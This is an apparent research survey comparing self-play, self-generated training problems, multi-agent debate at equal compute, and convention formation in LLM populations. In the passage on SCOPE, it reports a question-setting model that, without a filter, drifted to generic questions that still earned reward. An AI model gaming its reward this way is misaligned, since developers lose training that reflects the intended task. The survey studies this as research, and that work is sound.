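*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The program, AlphaZero, is given the rules and begins by playing random moves against itself. For each position, its network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses this output to search possible continuations, and the search usually finds better moves than the network alone. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the result of the game. This improves later searches, which give the network better moves to learn from.

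After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that judged positions by rules people had written and tuned for years. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero also found the twelve most popular human openings by itself during training.

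AlphaZero learned chess without human knowledge of the game, but its success doesn't show that a learner needs an opponent. Silver and colleagues compared it with programs built by other methods, not with a version trained without self-play. Much of what the network learned came from its own search, which a lone learner can also use, for instance to solve a puzzle. Compute also mattered a great deal, since 5,000 specialised chips generated the practice games.

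### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players build economies and armies while seeing only part of the map. Many of its strategies form cycles, where one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore trained their program, AlphaStar, against a league of opponents and not only against its latest self (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

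AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games. The league's main agents then played against themselves and all past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Agents called main exploiters played only the current main agents, looking for weaknesses for the main agents to fix. League exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 chips each and produced almost 900 saved players. Imitation alone had made the agents better than 84% of ranked human players, and the league raised this to 99.8%.

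Vinyals and colleagues also tested simpler versions on one map, with less training. They rated these versions on the Elo scale, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games for every loss.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Opponents, but no human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then opponents | 1,020 |
| Same, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
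| Same, plus a reward for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| Same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Same, plus league exploiters | 1,824 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent, rated 418. Training against opponents raised the rating only 84 points above that of an agent that just imitated human games, but 604 points when human games kept guiding what the agent tried. Adding exploiters raised the rating another 284 points, enough to win about 84% of games against the version without them. Some of this last gain may have come from the extra compute that exploiters use.

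These results show that opponents and human knowledge can depend on each other. Human games led the agents to strategies that they would almost never have found by chance, and opponents made them much better at using those strategies. The choice of opponents also mattered. An agent that played only itself had nearly the same rating as one that also played its past versions (1,519 against 1,540), but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

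### Why variety shrinks at the top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of when a learner needs many opponents. They picture a game's strategies arranged by skill, with the strongest at the top. The width at each height is the number of strategies at that level of skill that beat one another in circles. They expect games that people enjoy to have roughly the shape of a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

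Such games provably contain enormous circles of strategies. Suppose two players use their early moves to signal a number to each other while either can still win. Both could then consult the same table, which lists who should win for every pair of numbers, and play to win or lose accordingly. The table can contain any pattern, including a long circle. This gives a circle of at least 47 strategies in noughts and crosses and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go.

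These strategies are weak because they often lose on purpose. A player who tries to win every game has far fewer sensible options, so variety shrinks as skill rises. Czarnecki and colleagues support this part of their argument with experiments rather than a proof. They built about 1,000 players of varying strength for each of several games and found the expected drop in variety in the games that people play for fun. But in Blotto, a game from mathematics textbooks in which players divide troops among battlefields, variety kept growing with skill.

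The shape determines how many opponents a learner needs. Suppose the learner keeps a list of opponents and always looks for a strategy that beats all of them. With only one opponent on the list, it can go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the list contains every strategy in the circle, none of those strategies beats the whole list, so one that does must come from a higher level of skill. The wider the level, the longer the list has to be. In the experiments, learners with short lists kept going in circles, while learners with long enough lists nearly always reached the best strategies.

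A learner that starts with human knowledge starts at a higher level of skill, where levels are narrower, so it can manage with fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that developers can trade knowledge built into an agent against the complexity of the league it trains in. This favours design, since built-in knowledge can partly replace opponents. It also helps explain why, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues concede, two-player zero-sum games tend to run out of novelty. But the argument covers only such games, and most of what people want from language models isn't a contest.

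### Reasoning models without an opponent

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, learned to reason without training against other agents. Its developers used reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, and a program rewarded the model when its answer was correct. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes R1 as the first model with publicly available weights to match or surpass o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek also showed that the method works on a base model that hasn't seen worked examples of such reasoning.

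Developers have since made this kind of training an important part of building reasoning models. Its success is the best evidence against the claim that learners need other learners, at least for mathematics and programming. Defenders can answer that people had to collect the problems and that any fixed collection eventually becomes too easy.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model learns little from problems it almost always solves. The model tries each problem several times, and training rewards the attempts that do better than average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, comparing them teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem half the time will get mixed results in eight attempts with a probability of 1 − 2 × 0.5⁸, or 99%. Once it solves the problem 99% of the time, that probability falls to 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. Most of the compute is then wasted unless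 someone supplies harder problems. An opponent can supply them automatically, but so can a program that sorts a large collection of problems by difficulty.

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a single human example worked almost as well as training on thousands. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities the model already acquired from text in pretraining. If so, a rise in test scores after self-play doesn't prove that the model learned anything new from its opponent.

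### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid using problems written by people. In their system, a language model writes a short program and an input, and the programming language Python runs the program to get the output. The same model then has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from example inputs and outputs. Python also checks its answers.

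The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. The reward is 1 minus its success rate on the puzzle, or zero if it always or never solves it. A puzzle it solves 25% of the time earns 0.75, and one it solves 75% of the time earns 0.25. This makes the puzzle-setter more like a demanding teacher than an opponent, since impossible puzzles earn nothing.

The model practised only on programming puzzles but also improved at mathematics. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4 for a 7-billion-parameter version, and from 23.9 to 39.1 for a version specialised in programming. The next table compares the model's combined mathematics and programming scores with those of the best models that learned from ready-made problems, grouped by starting model.

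| Starting model | Before training | Ready-made problems | Own puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat every rival of its size, but it started from the programming version. With the other two starting models, training on ready-made problems worked better. The rivals were also trained on different subjects and numbers of problems, so these aren't comparisons at equal compute. Still, a model trained without human-made problems came close to models trained on thousands of them, which saves a lot of human work even if it doesn't lead to higher ability.

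When Zhao and colleagues trained the model only to solve puzzles, not to set them, the combined score fell by just 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the model its past puzzles and asking for something different. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than training the puzzle-setter. However, the same network set and solved the puzzles, so the puzzle-setter could still change as the solver improved. A true test of learning without a partner would need puzzles from another source.

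Larger models gained more. On puzzles like those used in training, a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off, while 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving after 200 training steps.

### Games that improve mathematics

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), language models played noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Each player's moves set the problems for the other, and the rules decided who won. After 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, though it had practised only the games. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7%.

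Liu and colleagues also replaced the improving opponent with fixed ones. Training against random moves failed completely. Against two ordinary language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than with self-play. This is evidence that opponents should improve along with the learner.

Liu and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. The learner that trained against Google's Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384. They interpret this as a sign that it was exploiting Gemini's fixed habits, but a learner that was simply getting better at the games would also have won more. The self-play learner won between 50% and 52% of its games against its version from 16 steps earlier. They take this as a sign of a steady challenge, but a player that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its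 recent self.

The self-play model could also have had more practice. When a model plays itself, it can learn from both players' moves, but against Gemini it can learn only from its own. The same number of games would therefore give the self-play model about twice as many moves to learn from.

Other results suggest that different kinds of training can produce much of the same benefit. In six games against a stronger version of Gemini, the model trained through self-play on all three training games won 59.5% on average, while a model with ordinary instruction training won 57.6%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had already learned to reason, gained only 1.4 points on the reasoning tests from self-play. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which a lone learner improved at mathematics by practising visual games, so this kind of transfer doesn't require an opponent.

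Self-play also failed without careful engineering. In some games, the first player has an advantage, so a win is weaker evidence that it reasoned well. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, a first player that wins 60% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Liu and colleagues subtract this average from each reward, which makes a win worth 0.8 and a loss −1.2. Without the correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

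### When the questions stop teaching

Most later work has used one model to set questions and another to answer them, and the main difficulty has been keeping the questions useful. *SPADE* (2026) describes an influential example from 2025 called R-Zero, which trained two copies of a language model separately. The question-setter earned rewards for questions that the solver answered inconsistently, a sign that the solver was uncertain. Separate copies did better than a single model in both roles, which is some evidence that a distinct partner helps, though training two copies may also take more compute. Progress still levelled off after a few rounds.

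According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero typically levels off or gets worse after three rounds, and its scores drift back towards those of the starting model. Its questions may look varied but keep testing the same few skills. For example, "How many apples are left?" and "How many coins are left?" both test subtraction. A system that encouraged variety in the skills kept improving for five rounds, still far short of the endless progress that the theory of autocurricula predicts.

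*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play lasts only if each round adds information that the model can learn from. Earlier methods, in which a model practised on its own best answers, stopped working once it had exhausted what it could already produce. Several systems from 2026 therefore bring in something from outside:

- In *SCOPE* (2026), the question-setter works from documents, and a fixed copy of the starting model writes the marking criteria and rejects bad questions. When the researchers removed this filter, the question-setter drifted towards generic questions that had nothing to do with the documents but still earned rewards.
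- *J-Zero* (2026) uses another model as a judge. The question-setter gains when the solver scores badly, but loses reward if its questions are repetitive or malformed.
- *INFUSER* (2026) rewards the question-setter when practice on its questions makes the solver better at a chosen set of target problems.
- In *Evolve on Graph* (2026), published in October, one model turns chains of facts from a database into questions and then answers them. The database makes it possible to check the answers.

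These additions give interaction a narrower role than it has in the view that learners need other learners. The partner adjusts the difficulty, while documents, databases and target problems that people chose supply much of the content or direction. The system also goes wrong without a filter that somebody designed, so it's hard to attribute the whole gain to the partner.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

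To find out what an opponent adds, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of having more problems or better-matched ones. They could do this with programming puzzles:

1. Train one copy of a model, the "partner copy", with a partner that sets puzzles and learns from the results. Save every puzzle in order.
2. Train a "replay copy" on the saved puzzles in the same order, with different random choices along the way. It gets everything the partner wrote, but nothing adapts to it.
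3. Train a "matched copy" on a large library of existing puzzles. At each stage, pick puzzles that it solves about as often as the partner copy solved its own, on an equally varied range of topics.
4. Train a "random copy" on puzzles picked at random from the same library.
5. Give all four copies the same compute in total, including what the partner uses to write puzzles and learn, and what it takes to measure difficulty for the matched copy. Record how many hours people spent on the library.
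6. Repeat the training several times, continue until the scores level off, and test every copy on a different subject, such as mathematics.

Suppose the partner copy scores 50, the matched copy 49 and the random copy 44. Well-matched difficulty then accounts for 5 of the 6 points, and the partner for at most 1. If the replay copy also scores 50, the partner wrote good puzzles, but responding to this learner made no difference. The result would favour interaction if the partner copy kept improving long after the matched copy had levelled off, especially if adding more puzzles to the library didn't help.

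Absolute Zero and SPIRAL each include only part of this experiment. Absolute Zero compares its model with others that used ready-made problems, but it doesn't match the difficulty or the compute. SPIRAL comes closer because it keeps the games the same and changes only the opponent. But its fixed opponents stay at one level, so the learner loses both an opponent that adapts to it and one of suitable strength.

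Researchers could test whether the opponent's learning matters or only its level of difficulty. They could save the opponents from one self-play run and have a new learner face them in order of strength, moving up whenever it won too easily. Its opponents would always be about as strong as it was, but none would be learning from it. If the new learner did as well as a self-play learner with the same compute, a suitable level of difficulty would be enough, even without an opponent that learns.

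## Do several agents outperform one at the same cost?

Developers can set several trained agents to work on one problem, and the group often beats a single agent. But the group usually uses more compute, so its better results may come from the extra compute rather than from having several agents. Most of that compute goes to processing tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

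Suppose five agents debate a question for three rounds. The question takes 500 tokens and each answer takes another 500, so one agent answering alone spends 1,000. The debate consists of 15 answers, which cost 15,000 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the latest answers of the other four. This adds 2,000 tokens per agent per round, or 20,000 in total. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula: a debate among K agents over T rounds costs as much as

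KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the agent writes (here 0.5). That comes to 15 + 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 35. An equal-budget comparison would set this debate against 35 separate answers, not against one.

### What a vote gains without discussion

Separate answers are useful because a majority vote can combine them. In the earlier example of the three advisers, voting raised accuracy from 70% to 78.4% when their mistakes were independent, and didn't help when their mistakes were identical. Five independent advisers would reach 83.7%. Copies of one model probably share some of their mistakes but not all. If three copies, each right 70% of the time, answer independently on half the questions and identically on the other half, their majority vote is right 74.2% of the time.

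Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each agent is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three independent agents is right 35.2% of the time. With more possible answers, the right one only needs to get the most votes. If each agent gives it 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer will almost always win when enough agents vote.

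The agents don't have to communicate for any of this, so a debate deserves credit only for what it adds to a vote.

### What discussion adds to a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured this directly in *Debate or Vote*. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and took a majority vote. They then let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own for two, three or five rounds. They tried three ways of organising the discussion, which made nine kinds of debate.

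| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | Best of nine debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% |

The best debates did better than a single agent, but the vote did better still. It also took less computation, because it used only the agents' answers from before the debate. Longer discussion didn't help. When every Qwen agent read every answer, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Debate did slightly better than the vote on a few tests, such as formal logic.

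Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent gives every possible answer a weight and adds 1 to that weight each time it sees an agent choose the answer. Suppose all five agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each gives the right answer 60% of the time. In a typical round, three agents answer correctly and two don't, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the chance of a right answer stays at 60%. A lucky round in which all five are right raises it to 80%, and unlucky rounds lower it, but on average it remains 60%, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

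In this model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Supporters of debate would dispute that assumption. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate should help. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence than wrong ones.

In a second model, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, agents can persuade each other toward right or wrong answers. If each round corrects 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones, agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 12 points and lose 6, rising to 66%. Agents that start at 90% gain 3 points and lose 9, falling to 84%. The break-even point is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. The same debate can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one, which may be why results that held for older models fail for newer ones.

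A group's results also depend on the decision method its designer chooses. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), requiring agents to reach a consensus improved results by 2.8% on knowledge tests, while voting improved them by 13.2% on reasoning tests.

### One agent with the whole budget

Instead of generating more answers, a developer can let one agent think for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared this with several kinds of agent group (an LLM is a large language model). They used FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require a chain of facts. Answering a four-step question might mean finding a singer's home town, the tallest building there, its architect, and the architect's birthplace.

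The experiments used four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had a limit on its total thinking tokens, set between 100 and 10,000, which a group had to divide among its members. In one kind of group, a planner split the question into steps and a chain of workers passed their results along. In another, two agents answered and then criticised each other. In a third, several agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer. The table gives average accuracy over all the models and both sets of questions.

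| Thinking tokens | One agent | Chain of workers | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A hundred tokens is too few for useful reasoning, so the groups' lead there means little. At every larger budget, the single agent had the highest average, but its lead over debate shrank to less than a point, so the title's "outperform" is a little strong for the larger budgets. Debate won in some cases, such as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, where it scored 47.0% to the single agent's 41.9%. A single agent told to first consider different readings of the question reached 45.5%, so most of that gap came from how the agent used its budget.

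Agents could stop before using their full token budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically used fewer than 300, while the chain of workers used about 500. The single agent was still right more often, with 124 questions that only it got right, compared with 72 that only the chain did. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other names, which sometimes turned up an answer the single agent had missed but more often led the chain away from the question.

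### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a group's members write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. This is the data processing inequality. If an agent reads four clues and sends a colleague a summary that mentions three of them, the colleague can't recover the fourth from the summary. A perfect summary would only be as good as the original clues. A single agent that makes perfect use of C will therefore do at least as well as any agent that has to work from M.

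No real model uses its context perfectly. Models overlook facts in long documents, for example, and a summary that drops the irrelevant pages might help them. If the inequality predicted how real models perform, a chain of thought wouldn't help either, because it adds no information beyond what the model started with. Yet models reason better when they write one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that a limited reasoner can benefit from more computation on the same information, and that debate is one way to use that computation. Experiments have to determine whether debate works better than longer thinking or more votes.

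Tran and Kiela tested the assumption that a single agent uses its context perfectly. They replaced some of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's context with random ones. The single agent was ahead with 30% replaced, but the chain of workers was clearly better with 70% replaced. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The result confirms that groups can gain when a single agent uses its context badly. It doesn't show that this happens with ordinary documents, which are rarely so damaged.

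### Why studies disagree

Researchers have reported both large gains and clear losses from using groups of agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that many of these researchers mixed up three ways to use compute: more samples, more thinking, and more agents that read one another's work. *PACE* re-examines 516 group set-ups from nine studies, including those by Choi and colleagues and by Tran and Kiela. In 123 comparisons, the group beat a single quick answer and the study had also tested repeated sampling. In 53 of these, the group did not beat repeated sampling.

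Studies that control for different things can therefore reach different conclusions about similar systems. In one of the nine, groups of agents scored on average 0.7 percentage points below a single answer and 4.1 points below a vote among five answers. In another comparison, the two sides had different tools and scored 96.5% and 57.0%. Groups also looked good when agents had only 100 tokens for thinking, and on searches they could run in parallel.

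*PACE* proposes an asymmetric rule for judging such results. If a single agent does as well as a group while spending no more, the group has gained nothing by communicating. To show a gain, the group must beat a single agent that spent at least as much. The rule is sensible because researchers can apply it even when the two budgets aren't equal.

Across the nine studies, groups averaged 4.2 points behind single agents that could take repeated samples or had a similar budget. That average may not be typical of all groups, because six of the studies were sceptical audits and one study supplied over a third of the set-ups. The result also depends on how systems are classified. *PACE* treats Tran and Kiela's chain of workers as a single agent thinking for longer, and leaving it out turns the average deficit of Tran and Kiela's groups from 0.7 points into a lead of 0.2. The evidence better supports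 the claim that groups have no consistent advantage than the claim that they usually lose.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test on 250 multiple-choice exam questions, using copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. In another version of the debate, the agents received messages about a different question and still scored 55.0%, so what the other agents said made little difference, at least for this model.

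### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Exam questions may be a poor test of teamwork, since there is little work to share. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one that studied societies of thought) tested agents on six kinds of longer task that required them to use tools and react to what they found. It compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, working alone and in four kinds of group. One group had a manager, one let the agents talk as equals, one combined the two, and one allowed no contact and joined the agents' results. The changes in the table are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

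| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with best group | Change with worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations. A single agent has to do all this in turn, and tended to search too narrowly. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because its three steps depend on one another: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft. A group with a manager assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though any of them could have checked both at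 once, and then spent its effort on messages about the task.

The groups and single agents had the same step limit, but by Kim and colleagues' count the groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. Under the rule from *PACE*, this makes the groups' losses more convincing and their gains less so. The groups did worse at crafting even with the extra tokens, and those tokens may explain some of their success in finance.

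Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The software and crafting results fit this threshold, but the office results don't, since single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time and the best group still did better. Command-line tasks were below the threshold, yet the group with a manager did much worse than one agent. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it, so 45% is a rough guide. If the threshold holds even roughly, groups will help on fewer of today's tasks as models improve.

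### When copies agree

When copies of a model debate, their agreement can be very weak evidence that their answer is right. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, the replay of human discussions described earlier, used the Wason puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from one human participant's answer. With the model in reasoning mode, 12% of groups agreed on a wrong answer when the puzzle used its familiar letters and numbers, and 74% did when words such as "maple" and "birch" replaced them.

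The agents may have agreed without persuading one another. In a version of the familiar puzzle where they couldn't see one another's messages, 91% of the groups in reasoning mode were still unanimous. In the same model's ordinary chat mode, 31% of groups were unanimous without seeing messages, compared with 87% when the agents could read them. Copies of a model can agree because they reason alike or because they defer to one another, and either way five matching answers are much weaker evidence than five independent ones. The exam debates in *PACE* also suggest that discussion spreads errors. The debating agents unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that never communicated.

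Debate can make agents' reasoning less faithful to the evidence even when their answers stay correct. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) had agents judge scientific claims against a supplied text, then checked whether the text supported each statement in their responses. In one form of debate, the agents kept 88% of the accuracy they had without debating, but their score for supported reasoning fell by 43%. The data processing inequality would lead one to expect this, because evidence lost in an early round can't be recovered if each round uses only the previous round's messages. A version in which agents kept returning to the text recovered 98% of the original score.

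These figures depend heavily on the scoring method. Shin asked people to rate the same kind of reasoning, and they agreed with one another barely more often than they would have by chance. There was therefore no reliable human judgement to check the score against. Still, whether the agents went back to the evidence matters to anyone who plans to read an AI system's reasons as well as its answer.

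### Parallel work, fresh context, diversity and coordination

Parallel work has the best record. In financial analysis, working in parallel without contact accounted for about 20 of the 28 percentage points that the best group gained, and the manager for at most the other 8. The most obvious benefit of parallel work is speed, which an equal-budget comparison doesn't measure. Genewein and colleagues' example is Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a 500,000-line tool for running JavaScript, which agents translated from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A translation like this suits parallel work because agents can handle many files at once and compare each with the original. To show that several agents beat one at the same cost, someone would have to repeat the port with a single agent and the same compute. That agent might produce equally good code but take longer.

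When agents divide up a program, each part can pass its own tests and the whole can still fail, for example because one agent records times in seconds and another expects milliseconds. The agents need either shared conventions or enough messages to discover the conflict, and messages use tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight, while the total kept rising as groups grew. Measuring tokens per agent can therefore make groups look more efficient than they are. If one agent needs 800,000 tokens and eight agents need 200,000 each, the figure per agent falls by three quarters while the total doubles.

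Companies may reasonably pay for the extra tokens that multi-agent systems use. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic's 2025 account of its own multi-agent research system attributes much of the apparent advantage of such systems to extra compute. Kim and colleagues cite the same account for the figure that these systems use 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A customer who wants a thorough search the same day may accept that cost, because a group of agents is a practical way to use a lot of compute quickly, even if it gets no more out of each token.

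Splitting work among agents also gives each one a fresh context. An agent that receives only the pages it needs can't be distracted by the rest, which may be why the chain of workers did better on badly damaged text. But a single agent could get the same benefit by writing notes, clearing its context and starting again from the notes.

Diversity should improve a vote by making the agents' errors less alike, but a weak agent can cancel the benefit. If two agents are right 80% of the time and a third is right 55% of the time, their majority vote is right 81.6% of the time even if their mistakes are independent, which is hardly better than one strong agent alone. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama 3.1 8B with a small Qwen model, their errors became less alike, but voting accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. Combining different models may still be worthwhile when they are about equally good,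 but the gain would come from the vote, which doesn't require them to exchange messages.

Coordination should matter most when each agent knows something the others don't. *PACE* tests this with puzzles about choosing among four candidates. Five agents all see the same four clues, which favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further clues that favour the right one. Agents that debated chose correctly 18.2% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a vote among separate agents at nearly the same cost. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%. Agents that received messages about a different puzzle also scored about 25%. Every agent mentioned all of its own clues in only 6% of the puzzles.

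Putting all the evidence in one place works far better when nothing prevents it. A single copy of the same small model, given every clue, chose correctly 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. A larger model might share its clues more reliably, and a group may be the only option when information has to stay separate, as it does between companies with trade secrets.

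## Do populations of deployed agents develop what nobody designed?

Teams that developers design have no consistent advantage over a single agent with the same compute. But agents also meet at run time without assigned roles, and they may then develop things that nobody planned. Supporters of this idea claim that populations of agents form conventions, which are shared habits that are useful because everyone follows them, such as driving on the left. They also claim that populations form institutions, like the herders' fine for extra cows. Their boldest claim is that populations gain abilities that no member has. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a population can form conventions without forming institutions or gaining new abilities.

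### How a population settles on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested conventions with a naming game, in which players score by choosing the same name as their partner. They used 24 copies of one language model, with ten letters as the possible names:

1. A program picks two agents at random and shows each the ten letters in a random order.
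2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. The program adds the result to each agent's memory, which covers its last five games, and picks another pair.

The instructions describe a game with one other player and never mention a population. Two agents that choose at random match one time in ten, so at first each can expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points a game. The researchers tried Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with every model the whole population came to use one letter. All but Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, as did populations choosing among 26 letters.

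A simple mathematical model whose agents only remember names and guess from them produces nearly the same curve. So forming a convention takes very little intelligence, and a population that forms one hasn't shown any new ability.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents worked out anything for themselves. They point out that the game's code makes an agent drop its other names after a match, so it will repeat the name that worked. They also suspect that language models have learned from published research how such games end. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, though fewer could predict how the game would end.

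Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that repeating what worked explains how two agents agree, but not how a whole population does, because different pairs begin by agreeing on different letters. If every agent stuck to its first success, the population would never settle on one letter. The models they questioned also took the game to have only two players, so the models can't have been following a plan for a whole population. The reply convincingly explains how agreement spreads, but it doesn't show that agents would coordinate so readily if they had not been trained on text about coordination. Barrie and Törnberg think testing this would take a completely new game or strict control of the training data.

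### Why some names win more often

Some of the ten letters won much more often than about a tenth of the time, the rate expected if nothing favoured any letter. This happened even with Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose agents showed no significant preference when they chose their first letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias.

In a version with only two names, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M in 50.8% of their first games and 48.7% of their second, both too close to half to count as a preference. In their third games, they chose it 56.3% of the time. The difference came from how they reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This made M slightly more common, so agents that chose it were more likely to succeed, and it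 became more common still.

The researchers got the figures above by giving one agent at a time different memories, so each agent has the preference but shows it only after certain experiences. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far when it cites this experiment as evidence of collective biases that can't be traced to individual agents. But finding the preference by testing agents one at a time is hard in larger games. With ten letters, a game between two agents has 100 possible outcomes, so a memory of five games can take 100⁵, or 10 billion, forms. Running the population is much easier than testing them all.

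Repeated runs of the same game ended with different letters, so the researchers' design didn't determine which letter won. But the letters that won most often differed between models, so how developers build a model affects each letter's chance of winning.

The researchers also tested how firmly a convention holds by adding agents that always used the other name. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the population already used. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations switched from the weaker name to the stronger one without any committed agents. Someone who controls very few agents can therefore sometimes choose a convention for the whole population, and an outsider who sees only the result may think it arose by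 itself.

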